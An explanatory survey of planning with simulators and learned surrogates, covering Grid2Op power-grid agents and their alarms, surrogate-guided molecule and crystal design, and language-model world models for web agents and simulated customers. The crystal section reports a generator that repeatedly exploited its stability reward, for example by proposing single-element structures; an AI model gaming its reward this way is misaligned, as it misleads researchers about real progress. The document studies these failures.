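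An agent relieves overloads mainly by switching, which means connecting or disconnecting a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation. Switching changes the paths the current takes and costs little, and there are over 70,000 possible switching actions. The agent can also change how much each power plant produces, but this costs more. About once a day, a program called the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for two to eight hours, choosing heavily loaded lines more often.

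### Where the test and the grid diverge

An agent can test an action in a simulator before taking it, much as a human operator would. The physics of current flow is well understood, so the test goes wrong mainly when its assumptions about the next few minutes are wrong. According to *Observation*, a page in the documentation for the competition software Grid2Op, the simulator in the first competition of the series combined the grid's last known layout with forecasts of production and demand. According to comments in the Grid2Op code, there is no single way to forecast how line limits will behave, which lines will be available or what other actions will happen in the meantime. The agent also can't foresee the opponent's next attack.

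For longer plans, Grid2Op's *Simulator* lets an agent test several actions in a row, but it leaves out even more. The opponent never attacks, equipment can be reused immediately, and overloaded lines never disconnect. A ten-step plan can therefore depend on a line that would have disconnected at step three.

The same tool offers a stricter test, which removes each line in turn after the proposed action and checks whether any other line overloads. Engineers describe a grid that passes this test as "N-1 secure". Suppose an action lowers the load on a line from 105% to 80% of its limit, but losing a neighbouring line would then raise that load to 120%. The action would pass the ordinary test but fail the N-1 test.

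### Alarms and the attention budget

The 2021 competition added alarms, which work as follows.

1. At each step the agent may send an alarm along with its action. It should do so when it has little confidence that its actions will keep the grid running.
2. The alarm must name the area where the trouble will occur, out of three.
3. Each alarm costs 1 point from an attention budget, which can hold at most 3 points. The budget recovers at 1.5 points per day, so it takes 16 hours to earn back one alarm. An agent with less than 1 point can't send an alarm.
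4. If a blackout follows, the alarm counts only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand, and ideally 35 minutes beforehand. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too unspecific.

No real operator received these alarms or took over after one, so the agent carried on alone. The budget represents a person's limited attention.

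The total score, as the Grid2Op scoring code confirms, is 70% operating score and 30% alarm score. The alarm score for a scenario is 100 if there is no blackout and −200 if there is a blackout without a valid alarm. If there is a blackout after a valid alarm, it is

100 × (1 − ((k − 7)/5)²) × a,

where k is the number of five-minute steps between the alarm and the blackout, and a is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 2/3 if it did not. If several alarms are valid, the best one counts. (Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, but their published results match the squared version in the Grid2Op code.)

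| Alarm sent before the blackout | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 100 | 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 96 | 64 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 42.7 |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 10 minutes, or no alarm | −200 | −200 |

Needless alarms carry no direct penalty, but they use up the alarm budget. Suppose an agent with a full budget sends alarms at 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00 about overloads that it then fixes. It has about 0.1 points of budget left and can't send another alarm until midnight. If a blackout comes at 18:00, it scores −200. If it had sent one fewer alarm that morning, it could have warned of the blackout at 17:25 and scored 100, raising its total for the scenario by 90 points. If there is no blackout, the agent scores 100 however many alarms it sent.

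### What the leading entries did

The winning entry, Xd_silly, used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the load on each line. It searched for sequences of up to four actions, then tested the best ones in the simulator. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear the overload. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, picked actions one at a time from a prepared list, using rules and the simulator. It based its alarms on rules about overloads and disconnected lines, and on a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate.

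| Entry | Total score | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The top two agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina before four. Only one of these nine alarms earned full credit for the area, whereas random guesses among three areas would have been right about three times.

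In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agent's closest alarm came 10 minutes before the end, just too late to count. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) gives the time to react to an overload as two steps, which is also 10 minutes. So an agent that waits for an overload before sending an alarm will often be too late, especially after a sudden attack on an important line.

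The agents also sent many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. Xd_silly averaged 0.63 alarms per day and SupremaciaChina 0.78, which comes to roughly 80 and 105 alarms, respectively, given how long each scenario lasted. Some may have been reasonable requests for help with a problem that the agent then solved, but an operator would still have had to check every one.

One January scenario shows how needless alarms can leave an agent unable to warn of a real failure. SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal layout. Marot and colleagues write that it seemed not to know what it was doing. Xd_silly got through the same period with four actions and lasted almost the whole week. It still had enough budget to send a valid alarm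 20 minutes before its own blackout.

In two other scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right time, but only by luck. They then ran out of budget, and would probably have sent another alarm later if they could. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

### Alarm quality and operating skill

The five leading entries rank in the same order on operating score and alarm score, partly because an agent that avoids a blackout automatically gets the full 100 points for alarms. The top two agents each survived 16 of 24 scenarios, which alone would give an average alarm score of 66.7. Both finished below that because their alarm scores in the other eight scenarios were negative in total.

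Marot and colleagues also ran a test that separates the two skills. They gave the same alarm rule to an agent that never acts and to an expert agent that tests many actions in the simulator. The rule sends an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. Neither agent completed any of this test's 24 month-long scenarios.

| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, passive agent | Valid alarms, expert agent |
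|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus an N-1 test of the lines the opponent can attack | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The passive agent's failures are easy to predict because nobody fixes the overload. The expert agent fixes many overloads, so the same rule wastes its budget on problems the agent can solve. The expert agent's remaining failures have more complicated causes, so a more skilled agent's failures can be harder to predict.

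### Can a mistaken agent know that it is mistaken?

An agent that misjudges the grid may also misjudge its own chance of failure, which is the main objection to such alarms. Xd_silly raises no alarm if its search finds a sequence of actions that clears the overload in simulation. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the sequence will work, the agent carries it out without an alarm. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar module that raises an alarm when the agent can't solve an overload. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members share an error.

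One approach is to have a separate model predict the agent's failures from its record. For *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024), Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues collected data on about 40,000 blackouts from three agents in a later version of the competition. They trained several models to predict whether a grid would survive or would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model distinguished survival from failure in 87% of cases and did equally well on separate scenarios from the organisers.

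This model relies mostly on signs of stress, such as how long each line has been overloaded, and does not depend on the agent's own rating of its plan. It still predicted that the grid would survive in 38% of cases 25 minutes before a failure, because a sudden attack can bring down a grid that looked safe. In more than 4,000 of the recorded blackouts, the opponent had cut one particular line, after which the grid collapsed in under 15 minutes whatever the agent did.

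The 87% figure also comes from data in which half of the cases ended in failure. If only one in 100 stressful moments led to a blackout, and the model misclassified 13% of both the moments that did and those that didn't, it would raise about 15 false alarms for each correct one. The model also learned only from simulated blackouts, which don't include failures that the simulator can't produce.

Nobody can predict a random attack, but an agent can report which attacks it could not survive. In the 2023 competition, the agent could send an alert for each line that the opponent could attack, meaning that it expected a blackout soon after losing that line. Grid2Op counts an alert as wrong if the line is attacked and the agent survives, so agents now faced a direct penalty for needless warnings.

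Another approach is to check the action itself, however confident the agent is. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) puts a safety shield outside the learned agent to enforce safety limits during operation. The combined system also worked on a large grid not included in its training. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds a similar division in assistants built on language models, where the model interprets the request and conventional engineering software does the calculations. Such checks can catch a plan that breaks the laws of physics, but they can still approve a bad plan if they start from the wrong forecast.

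### Assistants for grid, rail and air traffic

AINETUS, a software assistant for power-grid operators, combines agents that suggest actions with functions that predict agent failure and estimate uncertainty. It is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and is also developing assistants for railways and air traffic control. The project's partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT. Bessa (2026) reports in *AINETUS* that the partners planned to bring the components together on a system at RTE in April 2026. The software is now open source, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.

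CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official account up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios for testing such assistants, with simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. It also describes procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) names GridOptions as the first AI assistant to reach a grid control room. It shows operators several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to keep operators from trusting the system too much or too little. Operators can see some of the alternatives to the top-scoring plan, but evidence from one faulty simulator could mislead them about every option. The paper does not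 report whether operators made better decisions with GridOptions.

Language-model assistants are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) connects them to a grid simulator so they can run studies for operators, and outlines how to evaluate them. It notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of such systems.

The Swiss Federal Railways' control system already offers dynamic routing options, and the German railway has an automatic dispatching assistant. AI4REALNET researchers are training a fast route planner to imitate the optimal routes that a slower one finds.

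Air traffic controllers have tools that predict flight paths and possible conflicts, but none that suggest what to do. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) draws on observations and interviews in UK air traffic control to examine how controllers build and maintain trust in their daily work. A follow-up study, *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), finds that controllers continually reassess colleagues, institutions and tools. It recommends training controllers in what an AI agent does well and badly, and monitoring the agent continuously once it is in use.

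Experts have also started to grade AI agents as they grade trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the basic course at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. An agent controls simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises it has not seen before, while an instructor grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then reviews the reports and decides whether the agent passes. One of the two agents tested follows rules drawn from expert interviews, and the other uses a simulator to search for the best flight paths.

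These agents control the traffic themselves, so the test does not show how a controller would respond to their advice. But instructors can notice a bad plan even if the aircraft never come too close. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft safely apart without any further ones, so an instructor can mark down a plan that relies on a later correction.

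## Molecules and materials proposed by optimising a predictor

Making a proposed molecule and measuring what it does may take weeks, and a computer can score millions of candidates in that time. Researchers therefore fit a surrogate, a fast learned predictor, to designs that a laboratory has already measured. They search for the design with the highest predicted score, and the laboratory then makes and tests it.

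Optimising a predictor to propose a molecule or material is planning with a single step, in which the action is to make the design and the surrogate predicts the resulting measurement. Errors can't build up along a rollout, because no prediction feeds into another. But the search still favours designs that the surrogate scores too highly, partly through the optimizer's curse and partly because it can reach designs unlike any in the data. The plan also can't be corrected partway, because a laboratory can measure a design only after making all of it, whereas a robot can replan after seeing the result of its first movement.

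### How a crystal gets its stability score

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a neural network to propose new crystals and recorded each way the training exploited their score. The network starts from random atom positions with no elements assigned, then gradually moves the atoms into place and gives each one an element. Training produces crystals in groups of 16 and makes those with rewards above their group's average more likely.

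The main part of the reward is stability. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other substances. Software therefore compares the crystal's energy per atom with the lowest that any mixture of known substances can reach with the same elements in the same proportions. These lowest energies form the convex hull, and a crystal's energy above the hull measures how unstable it is. In the benchmark that Prakash and colleagues used, a crystal counts as metastable if it lies no more than 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull.

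The score thus depends on a neural network called UMA, which predicts the crystal's energy, and a database, which supplies the competing substances. Suppose a new crystal has a predicted energy of −0.50 eV per atom and the best competing mixture has −0.65 eV per atom. The crystal is 0.15 eV per atom above the hull and fails the test. If the database lacks a substance in that mixture, and the next-best mixture has −0.45 eV per atom, the same crystal, with the same predicted energy, seems to lie 0.05 eV per atom below the hull.

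Gaps in the database can make a new crystal look more stable but never less, because removing a competitor either raises the hull or leaves it unchanged. A search for stable crystals will therefore tend towards combinations of elements that few people have studied.

### Five exploits and their fixes

Prakash and colleagues went through five versions of the reward before they reached one that held.

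| What earned a reward | What the training produced | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that hardly move when the software lets them settle | Nearly motionless structures with implausible energies | Reward low energy |
| Low energy compared with the pure elements | Structures with fluorine, up from 14% to 91%, in a model whose typical crystal was about 1 eV above the hull | Reward low energy above the hull |
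| Energy below the hull, without limit | Lithium–oxygen compounds apparently far below a hull with few entries | Give no extra reward below the hull |
| The same with a limit, plus a term for geometry | Oxygen–fluorine compounds with few known competitors | Withhold the score if there are fewer than 12 reference substances near the hull |
| The final reward without a rule for single elements | Pure elements in new arrangements | Give every single-element structure the lowest reward |

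Withholding the score from structures with too few references created the last loophole. These structures were neither rewarded nor penalised, so proposing one was safer than proposing a compound that might score badly. Their share rose from 19% to 58% during training, and almost all of the growth came from single elements.

One example was magnesium with its atoms in an unusual cubic arrangement. Its energy is close to that of ordinary magnesium, and the database holds few competing forms of magnesium. No entry has the same arrangement, so the benchmark counts it as metastable, unique and new, although nobody would call it a new material.

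Before reinforcement learning, 336 of 2,500 generated structures (13.4%) passed the benchmark. After reinforcement learning without the single-element rule, 939 passed, but 502 of them were single elements. The number of passing compounds rose only from 329 to 437, so the total overstated the improvement. With the rule, 1,138 structures passed (45.5%), and only four were single elements.

The exploit came from reinforcement learning rather than the original network. Another version, first trained on a database about 20 times larger, produced no passing single-element structures in 1,000 attempts. After reinforcement learning without the rule, it produced 104. A penalty for drifting from the original network had also failed to stop the earlier shift towards fluorine.

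Prakash and colleagues call all five cases reward hacking. The term fits the magnesium crystals, whose predicted energies were about right. The lithium–oxygen compounds were partly model exploitation, because UMA's predicted energies for them were also too low.

### What the quantum-mechanical check showed

UMA approximates density functional theory (DFT), a slower method that calculates energies from quantum mechanics. No version of the reward used DFT directly, so DFT provided a separate check. Prakash and colleagues ran it on 67 structures that had at least 12 references. DFT and UMA gave the same answer on whether the structure was metastable for 63 of them, and the two energies above the hull differed by an average of 0.016 eV per atom.

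For the final model, DFT agreed with UMA in 20 of 22 cases. With so few structures, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. One of the 20 agreements is weak. A cobalt–holmium crystal is rejected under both methods, but only narrowly under UMA, which put it 0.101 eV above the hull, compared with 0.283 eV for DFT.

DFT could not settle the cases with few references. It agreed with UMA on 19 of 21 such structures, but the DFT hull lacks the same competing substances as the UMA hull. These structures make up 23.5% of the final model's successes, and Prakash and colleagues treat them as candidates rather than discoveries. Calculating the energies of the missing competing substances could settle a promising case.

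The gain is also narrower than the rise from 13.4% to 45.5% suggests. There were eight new structures on or below the hull, and so fully stable, before the training and seven after it. Nearly all the improvement is in metastable crystals. Reaching the hull adds little to the reward, since a crystal 0.05 eV above the hull loses only 0.05 points, while being new and unique earns a whole point. The share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks also fell, from 94.1% to 69.8%.

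### Accuracy on the molecules a search produces

The DFT calculations tested the crystal score on structures that the search had produced, which is a harder test than the usual one on held-out data. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (Korkmaz, Izdebski and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for drug-like molecules, using docking scores. A program calculates these scores by fitting a molecule into a protein and estimating how strongly it would bind.

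For each of five proteins, the study trained a surrogate on the docking scores of 1,500 molecules, used its predictions to steer a molecule generator, and then compared predicted and actual docking scores. A hit is a molecule that docks better than the median known active compound and meets limits for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis.

| Protein | Correlation, held-out molecules | Correlation, generated molecules | Hits among random library molecules | Hits when steering by the surrogate | Hits when steering by real docking scores |
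|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARP1 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 4.0% | 45.6% | 67.3% |
| FA7 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 36.6% |
| 5HT1B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 24.3% | 76.9% | 91.4% |
| BRAF | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.0% | 21.6% | 58.5% |
| JAK2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 6.2% | 42.0% | 71.9% |

The average correlation drops from 0.83 to 0.30. Part of the drop may come from the generated molecules having similar scores, because a narrower range lowers the correlation even if the errors stay the same size. But the spread of scores would have to shrink to about a fifth for this to explain the whole drop. The correlations on generated molecules also varied a lot between runs.

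The surrogate still led the generator to far more hits than random choice would have found, but it was poor at identifying the best of the generated molecules. The 0.88 for PARP1 would have been a badly misleading measure of how much to trust the top-rated molecule.

Steering by real docking scores worked better for every protein, with the same total budget of 3,000 docking calculations. Surrogate error explains only part of the difference, because the generator also kept learning from the real scores.

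### Designs that laboratories made and measured

A docking score is only a prediction of what a laboratory would measure. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes large docking screens as "plagued by false positives", meaning molecules that rank well but are inactive. It tested newer AI models, which predict how a protein and a molecule fit together, on 506, 1,293 and 541 laboratory-tested compounds from three screens. The models struggled to pick out the false positives reliably.

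More search can still improve real results. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million for the same protein. The larger library contained about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules. In laboratory tests, hit rates rose with the docking score, and the larger screen produced more potent compounds. However, the laboratory tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen, which weakens the comparison. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other studies with the same pattern.

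Unlike generators, these screens choose from lists of molecules that suppliers can make on demand, which may limit how far the search can stray. But the lists have grown so large that researchers now also use surrogate models to predict which molecules are worth docking. The final choice may therefore rest on a predicted docking score, which is itself a prediction of how well the molecule binds.

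Protein design shows more clearly that distance from the training data matters. GB1 is a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* describes five GB1 designs at increasing distances from the training data. When the laboratory made them, only the nearest one dissolved properly.

*Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with thousands of GB1 designs from several kinds of network. The networks were trained on the same data, but they gave markedly different predictions about which designs far from that data would be good. Simpler networks did best close to the data. Convolutional networks, which are more elaborate, could design proteins far from the data that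 still folded but no longer worked, so a laboratory that checked only for folding would have counted these as successes.

Proposals far from the starting molecule can still work. In *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network*, researchers bred several generations of variants of a ribozyme, a piece of RNA that speeds up a chemical reaction, and measured each generation in the laboratory. They trained a neural network on the results, then ran another 100 rounds of mutation and selection using only its predictions. Some of the resulting variants worked with as many as 17 mutations, and one with 16 was about as active as the original. The laboratory generations had already moved away from the original, which probably gave the network useful data in the direction of the search.

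### Lowering predictions away from the data

If the search tends to find overrated designs, one remedy is to train the surrogate to rate them lower. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) introduced a widely cited version of this idea. During training, the method searches the current surrogate for highly rated designs and then adjusts the surrogate to minimise

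prediction error on measured designs + α × (average prediction for designs the search found − average prediction for measured designs).

The second term lowers the predictions where the search ends up and keeps them up where there are measurements, with the weight α setting how strongly it does so. This builds caution into the predictions, so the search needs no separate penalty. MOPO and MOReL, the planners for fixed logs, do not change the predictions and instead penalise or block unfamiliar actions.

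A more recent method, in Yang, Yuan and colleagues' *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026), measures how far each design lies from its nearest measured neighbours. Training lowers a prediction if it exceeds the neighbours' average score by more than a margin, and enforces a minimum uncertainty that rises with distance. The search then maximises the predicted score minus a multiple of the uncertainty. In the published formula, the margin also grows with distance, so the limit on the prediction itself is loosest for the most distant designs.

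A surrogate trained to make cautious predictions can still overestimate the candidates it selects. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, trained two surrogates with the same deliberately pessimistic method. When each picked the best of 100 candidates, one surrogate's picks reliably reached their predicted values, but the other's fell short 30% of the time.

### Ranking designs instead of predicting their values

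A surrogate, like a simulator, can predict badly wrong values and still lead to the right choice if it ranks the designs correctly. Small errors can also lead to the wrong choice. For example, if three designs have true values of 9, 8 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 8.2, 8.4 and 1, optimising it selects the second design although the first is better.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, therefore train on pairs of designs. Most pairs combine one of the best measured designs with a clearly worse one. If the surrogate's outputs for them are h(better) and h(worse), the training loss is

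max(0, 0.4 − (h(better) − h(worse))).

The loss is zero once the surrogate scores the better design at least 0.4 higher, so the surrogate isn't trained to match exact values. On five standard design tasks, this method had the best average rank of the seven methods compared, at 1.6. The margins were often small, and on the superconductor task an earlier ranking method, RaM, scored 0.514 against this method's 0.506. Korkmaz and colleagues also tested RaM on docking, where it beat the other existing methods on four of the five proteins but found fewer hits than their own method on all five.

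Lyu and colleagues support the approach with upper bounds on how often a surrogate places a good design below a clearly worse one. The bound is lower for ranking when good and bad designs have similar values and the training data are not too different from the best designs. This does not prove that ranking always makes fewer errors, because the comparison is between upper bounds, not actual error rates.

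A ranking surrogate's outputs have no units, so they can't forecast what the laboratory will measure. Someone who receives the proposal therefore isn't given an inflated prediction, but also has no predicted benefit to weigh against the cost of the test.

### What a fixed dataset can teach

Neither ranking nor caution can supply information missing from the data. Lyu and colleagues' limit gets worse the further the best designs are from the measured ones. When they trained surrogates on only the worst 60% of points from a test function with three peaks, misrankings likewise became more common further from the data, whichever training method they used.

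*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of a stronger limit. Some families of functions are easy to predict on average and easy to minimise when they can be queried freely, yet no method can reliably minimise them from a fixed dataset of realistic size. For one family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee finding a value less than about 0.5 above the minimum from such a dataset.

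The location of the best point depends on details that barely affect most other points. If ten alloys in a million score 100 and the rest score 50, a surrogate that always predicts 50 is right 99.999% of the time but doesn't help identify the ten.

Qian and colleagues argue that a surrogate needs to be accurate only at the points that a particular search will visit. They prove that this is enough for several standard methods, including following the slope downhill on a bowl-shaped function. Their own method, which trains on plausible search paths through the data, had the best average rank among 25 methods on the same five design tasks. The condition is a useful target, but a dataset may contain no measurements along the path that leads to the best design.

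### An audit before trusting the surrogate

Ma and Zhao proposed in August 2026 that developers should measure how far they can trust designs chosen using a surrogate, instead of inferring it from the surrogate's average accuracy. Their example uses R², the usual score for how much of the variation in the data a model explains. Of 10,000 designs, half have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. A surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one design whose true value is 0. Its R² is 0.9995, but that design has the highest prediction and is the one chosen.

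Their audit copies the way the surrogate will be used.

1. Draw a pool of candidates, for example 100, from the same source as in the real search.
2. Let the surrogate pick its favourite, which they call the champion.
3. Measure the champion with a real experiment.
4. Repeat with new pools, and use the results to set a minimum value that future champions should reach.

If the audit succeeds, the surrogate is licensed to choose designs until someone retrains it or changes the source of candidates. Such a licence took 120 measurements and allowed at most 20% of later champions to fall below the minimum. Ma and Zhao tested 12 licences this way, and all stayed within that limit, with 3% to 10% of champions falling below the minimum.

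A promise that the champion is nearly as good as the best design in its pool costs far more. Each round then needs a second measurement, of a fresh candidate that might beat the champion. Including m measurements to train the surrogate, the total is about

m + 2 × (N/ρ) × ln(1/δ),

where N is the pool size, ρ the failure rate one will accept and δ the chance that the audit is wrong. For N = 100, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the audit alone takes about 6,000 measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can give this guarantee for much less. At one experiment a week, it is out of reach.

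The licence that requires fewer measurements can soon save more than it uses. On a task with 15,625 neural-network designs, random testing needs about 100 measurements to find one in the top 1%. Letting a licensed surrogate choose from pools of 100 reduced this to about four, a 25-fold reduction. That figure excludes 200 measurements for training and 120 for the audit. With those included, the reduction is 6-fold for finding 25 such designs and 14-fold for finding 100, and the two methods need about the same number of measurements to find four. A smarter search without a surrogate would narrow the gap.

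The audits also revealed differences between surrogates that ordinary tests missed. Two surrogates built by the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but when they chose from pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated design and the other always did. Across 432 surrogates, the results of a 120-round audit of top picks correlated with the actual loss from bad choices at 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the task. The correlation between R² and that loss was as low as 0.33.

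Ma and Zhao tested this on machine-learning design tasks, where they could look up every candidate's true value, not on molecules or materials. Their guarantees cover only single choices. They leave open how to certify a step in a longer plan, where trusting one error can affect every later decision.

### When a biased surrogate still pays

If laboratory tests are cheap, an audit may be unnecessary. Ma and Zhao prove that when every reported value comes from a real measurement, a bad surrogate can only waste tests, not corrupt the results. In one experiment, a good surrogate reached a target quality after 94 measurements, compared with 204 for random choice. A deliberately biased surrogate did worse than random choice for most of the 340 measurements, but the reported values were still real. When they trusted the biased surrogate without testing its choice, it predicted a value of 0.43, but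 the actual value was 0.34.

The docking surrogates were also useful in this way, despite their weak correlations on generated molecules. A laboratory that can afford to test 50 molecules has little reason to care whether each prediction is right.

*Cell-Free Protein Synthesis as a Method to Rapidly Screen Machine Learning-Generated Protease* describes a way to test proposed proteins quickly by making them without growing cells. Researchers used it to test 10 model-suggested variants of one region of an enzyme and 32 of another, and both the average and the best activity improved.

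Testing the candidates the surrogate ranks highest is also an efficient way to repair it. When Ma and Zhao added errors to a perfect surrogate, correcting its highest predictions first restored its licence after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting predictions at random had not restored it after 6,400.

Cheap tests help less if people act on a wrong result before anyone checks it carefully. Ma and Zhao describe an autonomous laboratory, guided by predicted stability, that reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

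## Language-model agents that plan with simulated websites and users

A large language model can simulate almost anything people write about, whereas a surrogate model for molecules predicts one kind of measurement. It can describe the page that would follow a proposed click on a website, or write a customer's next message given the customer's problem and an agent's reply. Developers use language models as simulators for planning, testing and training because they don't have to write equations or run laboratory experiments first. The best evidence of errors in these simulators comes from studies of simulated people.

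### Imagining a click before making it

An agent that browses the web for someone can't experiment freely, because a click may place an order that the back button can't undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented WebDreamer, a planner that simulates the results of several actions before it takes one.

1. A language model receives a screenshot of the page, lists likely actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
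2. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. To plan further ahead, the model proposes a next action on the imagined page and describes its effect too.
4. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rates each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). An action's score is the average over several imagined sequences and ratings.
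5. The agent takes the action with the highest score on the real page, observes the result and starts again.

The table shows success rates in percent on three sets of web tasks. VisualWebArena uses private copies of websites, and the other two use live ones.

| Source of the predictions | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acts directly) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
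| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B, the same model trained on web pages | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

On two of the three sets, planning with the small model's predictions gave slightly worse results than not planning. Training that model on 3.1 million web interactions made its predictions nearly as useful as GPT-4o's. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had a model rate the actions directly, most of the gain on a group of shopping tasks disappeared.

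Planning two or three steps ahead reduced the benefit. The model tended to propose actions that would help with the task but were not available on the page it had just described. For example, a plan might rely on a "Return item" button that does not exist. These invented steps made every plan look roughly right, so the scores no longer separated good first clicks from bad ones. Gu and colleagues therefore used one-step planning in their main experiments.

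Researchers are still working on web agents with world models, as in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) and *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026). The success rates in the table come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

Many agents have to deal with people as well as web pages. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, an agent changes records in an airline's or a shop's database while a language model plays the customer from written instructions. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state.

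In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the 165 tasks, the scoring and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same. Three people attempted each task. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulated customers were too helpful, volunteering information early and seldom becoming annoyed. The table compares messages from people with messages from GPT-4o.

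| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, added that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. A person playing the same role typed fragments, failed an identity check, and took eight turns.

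A simulated customer can behave unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate. Zhou and colleagues averaged the gaps in success rate across levels of task difficulty. The gap between GPT-4o and people was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people.

The success rates also depend on crude scoring. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and judged a third of the conversations it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A more realistic simulated customer would not fix the scoring.

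In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers underestimated an agent's success with real people on some retail tasks and overestimated it on others. They ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each task with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each level from no successes to five. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

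Selection partly explains the first of these differences. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the hardest group probably includes some tasks that were just unlucky. Bad luck does not explain the fall from 60% to 39% well, because 60% is close to the simulated average for all retail tasks, but that result comes from only three tasks.

The gap also varies with the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a correction fitted to one group would be wrong for the other.

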